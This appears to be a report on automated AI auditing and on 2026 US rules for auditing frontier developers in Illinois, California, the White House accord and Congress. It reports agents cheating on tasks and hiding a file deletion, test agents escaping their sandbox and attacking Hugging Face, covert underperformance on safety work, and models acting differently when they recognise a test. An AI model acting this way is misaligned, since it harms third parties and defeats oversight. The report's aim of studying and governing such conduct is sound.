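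False alarms can outnumber correct ones when flaws are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 customised versions of a model, ten of which have a hidden flaw. An automated auditor finds 58 per cent of the flawed versions and wrongly flags, say, 10 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag about six flawed versions and 99 sound ones, so roughly 17 out of 18 alarms will be false. At Bowman's average pace of 24 minutes per model, one person could check all 105 flagged versions in 42 hours. The four flawed versions that the auditor missed are a bigger problem, because nobody will check them again.

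### The same tests on many models

Automated testing lets an outsider run the same tests on every new model. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It has 17 sets of tests and covers 78 models, though most of the models' reports include only some of the tests. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

One set of tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

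| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The exact order near the top means little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 per cent, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The gap between the first three models and the last two is too large for uncertainty of that size to explain. A company that wants an agent to work unsupervised could reasonably use this table to rule some models out, though the order depends on which hazard is tested. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material an agent reads.

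AI agents that cheat on tests can also harm people outside the test. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Anyone who runs thousands of tests like these therefore has to secure the test environment as well as protect the scores from cheating.

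Gray Swan chooses the models and pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. It is more independent than an auditor whose client pays for the published result, but a harsh score could still lose it business elsewhere. Like *Gender Shades*, the tracker lists competitors by name, side by side, which may embarrass the worst performers into improving. But Gray Swan can't make Google explain the 62.8 per cent, and the tracker only informs customers who see it.

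### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves better than usual, the audit will be too favourable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's good result in the first Petri run is harder to interpret because the model often speculated about whether it was in a test.

The average effect may be small, as it was in the Transluce experiment described earlier. An effect that small hardly matters to a comparison between a model that cheats in 1 per cent of runs and one that cheats in 60 per cent, but the effect could still be large in a few situations.

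To make its scenarios more lifelike, Petri 2.0 replaced vague or contrived ones with rewritten versions and added a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a new version if one looks implausible. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47 per cent, counting only cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall as well, but had no firm evidence of how much.

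Some models took fewer unrequested drastic actions when the scenarios were made more realistic. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the added realism had made the temptation less obvious, and that some models had missed it. An auditor who looked only at the scores could have mistaken this for restraint.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor model instructions, code and other material from real use. The "realism win rate", which measures how well audit transcripts pass for real ones, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The rate at which the targets cheated didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the less realistic audits hadn't been badly wrong about cheating. But many transcripts still didn't pass for real, and the result may not hold for other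 kinds of misbehaviour. Petri's third version includes an optional component that runs the target with the same instructions and surrounding software as the real product.

### Auditor models that do poor work

The auditor is also a language model and may have its own faults. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model had shown almost no gap. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, and its researchers didn't find the exact cause.

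OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and said that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. An open refusal would also harm an audit much less, because the people running it would know that the work hadn't been done. If an auditor model instead gives up early and reports no problems, its report looks the same as one from a model that searched thoroughly and found nothing.

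OpenAI's tasks weren't audits, and other models may behave differently. Still, automated auditing is safety work, and anyone who relies on it needs to know how hard the auditor tried. One way to check would be to mix models with planted flaws into the auditor's normal workload and count how many it catches. These tests would have to be unannounced, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. They would be of little use if the auditor could distinguish the planted cases from the real ones, so evaluation awareness is a problem here too. Using auditor models from two companies, as Petri 2.0 did, should also help, as long as they don't share the same fault.

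### More findings than repairs

Automated auditors can produce findings faster than anyone can deal with them. The clearest example so far is software security, where Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were fixed.

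The true share of flaws that have been fixed may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and some of the reports may have been recent. But someone still has to confirm that each reported flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers of free software are volunteers who never asked for an audit. A company that uses an AI system to find flaws pays for the search but leaves most of the remaining work to other people.

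Faults in AI models may be harder to repair than faults in ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a bug by changing a few lines, but a developer who wants a model to stop flattering users may have to retrain it, which can change other behaviour. Amsterdam's repair of its welfare model reduced one bias and made another worse. Each repair therefore needs another audit, which automation makes inexpensive, and a person may also have to decide again which fault is more tolerable.

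Sorting the findings by severity helps, and a developer can automate much of that too, but not the decision to delay a product. If 500 findings arrive a week before a release, a manager may read the ten that the judge model ranked highest and leave the rest for later. The company would then have a record that it knew about the other 490, which could matter in court but would do little to protect users in the meantime.

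### Who answers for an automated finding

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) examined 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 auditors. They found many tools for setting standards and evaluating systems, but much less support for discovering harms in the first place or campaigning for changes after an audit. They recommended building tools that support accountability as a whole, not just evaluation.

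Petri, which came out after their survey, fits the same pattern. It can test a model's behaviour in hundreds of scenarios overnight, but only in scenarios that somebody thought to write. A person on benefits who knows that a welfare agency's letters confuse people isn't involved unless the auditors ask them. People also still have to do the rest of the audit, such as establishing who can copy a company's models and whether managers ignored the last report.

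Automated auditing also adds to the problem of many hands. Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot that passed an automated audit, and the chatbot tells a patient to double a dangerous dose. Everyone involved has a plausible excuse. The clinic relied on the vendor, and the vendor relied on the audit firm. The audit firm used a popular tool with its standard scenarios, none of which involved doses. The tool's makers never promised that those scenarios were enough, and the developer of the judge model didn't know that anyone was using it for medical products.

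The signed findings that Brundage and colleagues propose would help here if the signature also covered the choice of scenarios and the reading of transcripts. Auditors would then have a reason not to rely on average scores and to find out how often their tools miss problems.

The signer still needs someone to report to. In the sabotage experiment, Bowman wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the three saboteurs. Bowman works for Anthropic, so in a real case the company would decide whether to act on his objection.

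## United States rules of 2026 for auditing frontier developers

If Samuel Bowman had objected to the release of a model that was a real saboteur, only Anthropic could have acted on it. Illinois has passed a law that will put audit findings about the largest AI developers before the state's attorney general, who can sue. California decided in 2026 to organise the auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. The White House got six companies to promise to bring in auditors, but passed no rules.

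### Whom the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, notes that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and that it did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. California and New York already required large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents.

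The Act applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only "large" developers need an audit, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Companies have less room to dispute whether these thresholds cover them than they do under New York City's hiring law, which lets employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists decisions. From January 2027, large developers must also file a yearly statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which have not. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and $100 million in revenue needs no audit, however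 dangerous its model may be.

The Act deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. An auditor under this law therefore has no reason to look for biased hiring decisions or bad medical advice.

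### What the auditor has to judge

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large if that is later, a developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, presents this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Levi and colleagues summarise the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act, but the statute limits it to one section, which leaves out the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Under that section, a large developer must:

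- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its models' weights, responds to incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally;
- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework.

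The developer writes the framework, so it also writes most of the criteria for its own audit. This gives a developer that expects an audit a reason to promise less. If it promises an outside test of whether each new model helps with biological weapons and then skips one, the auditor would have to report a deviation. The auditor might find nothing wrong at a company that promised only to consider outside tests and never had one done.

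Two other rules make this harder to exploit. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the public can see if it weakens its promises. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority, and to do this it needs an independent view of what good controls look like.

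Checking compliance with the ban on misleading statements could be the most demanding part of the audit. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two, while the private version called a higher figure plausible. An auditor in Illinois, who will have read both versions, might have to decide whether a public statement like this misleads people about a catastrophic risk. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably protect many such statements.

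### Access and independence

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid notes and copies. An auditor without notes will struggle to defend a conclusion six months later, though these restrictions are sensible for a document that explains how to steal a model.

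The Act doesn't say whether "materials" include the model itself or interviews with staff. Maurice Chiodo, who thinks auditors need access to people above all, would probably want more. Staff who work on the most serious risks have legal protection if they report a danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not if they report it to the auditor. An engineer with doubts about a safety test might have to go to the attorney general to be sure of protection, even if telling the auditor would have been enough to address the problem.

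The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares clearly counts, but it is less clear whether Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, could audit Anthropic. There is no rule on auditor rotation, no waiting period for auditors who used to work for the developer, and no limit on the other services an auditor may sell.

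The law includes some of the proposals from Brundage and colleagues. The auditor must list everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the methods and the information reviewed, and have the lead auditor sign the result. These rules should make a careless audit easier to recognise. But the Act sets no penalties for auditors, and Illinois has no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect their work.

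### What happens to the report

The developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The audit itself has no deadline. If the first auditors start work in January 2028 and take six months, as FTI did at X, the public will see the first reports around the end of July.

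The developer also makes the redactions. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Even the attorney general's right to see the report is subject to these redactions. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, and a court could probably order a developer to hand one over during a lawsuit. But the attorney general might first have to find something suspicious in the redacted version.

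A bad finding carries no automatic penalty, and the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. But a developer that fails to follow its own framework is breaking the law, so an audit report that documents this failure could give the attorney general grounds for a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest companies that need an audit. The EU's platform law would allow a fine of about $30 million for a company of that size. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at the second of their four levels costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. The developer would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act,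 though people harmed by a model keep any rights they have under other laws.

### Whether there will be anyone to hire

The main practical objection to the Illinois law is that it relies on a profession that barely exists. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, described a field with few organisations able to do rigorous and secure assessments, and no technical standards to make their work consistent. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have a detailed body of rules under that name, but no equivalent exists for frontier AI audits.

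*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on a proposed federal framework, raises the same problem. The framework assumed that private assessors would build a new industry from nothing. The institute argues that because there are only about five frontier labs to assess, a government-run service could be faster and more independent.

A shortage of auditors is probably not the biggest obstacle in Illinois. FTI needed ten people for about six months to audit X. If auditing a frontier developer took as much work, auditing five a year would require the equivalent of 25 full-time staff. A few accounting or consulting firms could supply that many by 2028, and the law lets a firm qualify by contracting with AI safety specialists. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also give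 the auditors practice.

The greater risk is that these firms will repeat what they did when auditing Europe's platforms, and check whether a procedure exists but not whether it works. Waiting for a mature profession wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since few people will train as auditors of frontier AI before anyone has to hire them. A legal duty creates demand for auditors, but there must also be a way to decide which ones are good enough, and Illinois has left most of that decision to the companies being audited.

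### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

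Earlier versions of the bills give an idea of how their sponsors expected this to work. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", to certify AI developers, and withdraw the designation from a body that did the job badly. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have had auditors enrol with California's Government Operations Agency and given the public a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

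The state's power to remove an auditor from the register matters more than the register itself. Anyone can send in a name and address, and a registered firm may look more trustworthy than it is. But an auditor that could lose its registration, and other clients as a result, has a reason to refuse when one client asks for a lenient report. This works only if the state finds out about lenient audits, and the auditor and client, who are best placed to notice one, both benefit from it. New York City waited for complaints about hiring software and received very few.

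Newsom's office described a framework and a register, but no requirement that frontier developers commission audits. If a developer volunteers for an audit, the auditor's access and the audit's scope will depend largely on what the two agree. A developer may volunteer because customers or insurers ask for an audit, or because it wants to impress regulators.

The 2025 version of SB 813 offered a much stronger incentive, because a certificate would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. This would have brought in many developers, but also made a lenient certifier very valuable. Someone injured by a certified model could have lost in court because of an assessment the developer had paid for. The Institute for Security and Technology wants developers to stay liable for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour of this kind, and the history of the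 PIP breast implants supports that view.

The California and Illinois laws could complement each other. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and a developer could offer an auditor's good standing in California as evidence. But Illinois doesn't require auditors to register anywhere, so removal from California's list would not automatically stop a firm from auditing under the Illinois law. Virginia's HB 797 also takes up the idea of independent verification organisations.

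### The incidents before the White House accord

The federal response followed a series of accidents during safety tests. In the best-known one, in July, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI later published an account of how the agents had coordinated (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

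Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

It isn't clear that Illinois would require a developer to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. If an incident injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage, it counts as a "critical safety incident" only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether the attack met each of these conditions.

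### Four layers of control and no penalties

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from President Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The signatories agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
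2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord creates no legal duties, sets no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that laws might follow. Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

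The accord is stricter than the Illinois law in one respect, because it makes a specific group responsible for getting problems fixed. A board committee that hears directly from auditors could be valuable. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord's fourth layer, warnings from the internal team should also reach directors who don't work for those executives.

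But directors owe their duties mainly to the company, and a committee may prefer to deal with an embarrassing finding quietly. It may also lack the power to overrule the person in charge. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him. An audit report that goes only to such a committee can improve a well-run company, but it does little when a company's leaders have decided to accept a risk that falls mostly on other people.

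### An auditor by 31 December

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who used to head the SEC. They agreed on the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, takes from a White House statement:

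| Date | What each company agreed to do by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Bring in an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls within the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check on compliance |

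The commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a narrow audit that starts the following summer.

The deadlines also fall in an awkward order, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor who arrives early could help shape the standards, but would then be judging a system they had helped design. The European rules for platform audits try to prevent this kind of conflict by banning auditors from selling related services.

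Four weeks is also very little time for six companies to find qualified people in such a small field. The first reports of the deadlines named no auditors. Anthropic may have the least to do, since METR and Accenture already have evaluators inside the company and the accord allows an "auditor or evaluator". The other five could choose an accounting firm, a security company or a small non-profit. The commitments don't settle what qualifies an auditor, the gap Desai complained about.

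### The three designs compared

These are the answers that Illinois, California and the White House accord give to the five questions about accountability:

| Question | Illinois | California | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria? | The developer, on subjects listed in the law | The state sets standards for auditors; the criteria for AI systems come from other laws or from the client | The developer, perhaps with standards that the six companies agree on |
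| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
| What may the auditor see? | All materials reasonably necessary | In a voluntary audit, what the developer agrees to show | No fixed right of access |
| Who reads the result? | The public and the state, with redactions | In a voluntary audit, the developer, which may share it | A committee of the developer's board |
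| What happens after a bad finding? | No duty to follow advice, but the state can seek a penalty if the developer broke the law | It depends on whether the finding shows a breach of another law | The committee should make sure that the company fixes the problem |

Under all three, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. None assigns auditors at random, as the experiment in Gujarat did, or pays them from a common fund. Illinois comes closest to funding one because it will charge large developers fees, but these will cover the state's own costs of running the Act, not the audits.

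Only Illinois gives people outside the company a right to read anything about the audit result. Its law would be considerably stronger if it also included a power to bar auditors, which a register makes possible, and a duty to repair serious faults, which the accord includes, though only as a request to directors. A legislature could add both without waiting for better tests of AI models.

The Illinois law also lets a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state has recognised it as at least roughly equivalent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

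### A regulator run by the industry

One federal alternative is a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. Firms that sell investments to the public generally have to join, and their fees fund FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

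An AI version could pay specialists more than a government agency usually can, change its tests without waiting for Congress, and require every member to accept the auditor it assigned. The six companies' meetings on standards might grow into something like this, but they have no power over a company that doesn't take part, and no agency has to approve the decisions made there.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can punish one without endangering its own budget. An AI body with only six members would depend heavily on each one. The members would also have much of the expertise it needed to write its rules. They might agree on standards that all six already met, or on ones that a smaller competitor couldn't afford. A regulator with real authority over the body could prevent some of this, and membership would have to be compulsory, so Congress would probably have to pass a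 law anyway.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the newsletter Transformer, compares three major federal proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, have it organise evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.

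Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast models become more capable. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

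Government evaluators would have access without needing a company's goodwill, which METR relies on at Anthropic. The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation without having to show that an audit had failed.

Approval before release depends heavily on the regulator having enough staff, as the Institute for Security and Technology noted about the framework it reviewed. Under that framework, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, developers could release models unexamined. Without the deadline, a staff shortage would instead delay every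 release, including models that made people safer.

Examining every release from six developers would take about 120 people working full time, even by the lowest estimate Stein and colleagues collected. Congress could easily fund this many people, but finding them would be harder.

The government has some advantages as an evaluator. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's access to classified intelligence, its secure computing facilities and its experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A private auditor checking whether a model's instructions for a weapon would work may not be allowed to see the evidence. OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one federal framework instead of many state laws, but it is right about classified knowledge. That point supports the recommendation by Stein and colleagues that public bodies be directly involved in testing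 for the most dangerous capabilities.

### When a false safety claim breaks the law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without any of these bills, because federal law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. The FTC would have an easy case against a developer that advertised an independent audit that never took place. A developer that said "auditors found no serious problems" after an audit too narrow to find any would be harder to pursue, but could still face FTC action.

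This gives the White House accord a little of the legal force it lacks. A company that falsely tells customers it has kept its commitments may be deceiving them, but the FTC has no claim to test if the company says nothing. The power to punish false statements works best alongside a duty to make statements, as in Illinois, where developers must publish a framework and may not mislead people about it.

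In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents about incidents and safeguards. Such an investigation can uncover records that no commissioned auditor would see.

The FTC's penalties are weaker than its powers of investigation. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change its practices, and can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. These orders often require outside assessments for many years, like the privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly. The FTC would therefore need to choose the criteria and read the reports more carefully than regulators did in that case.
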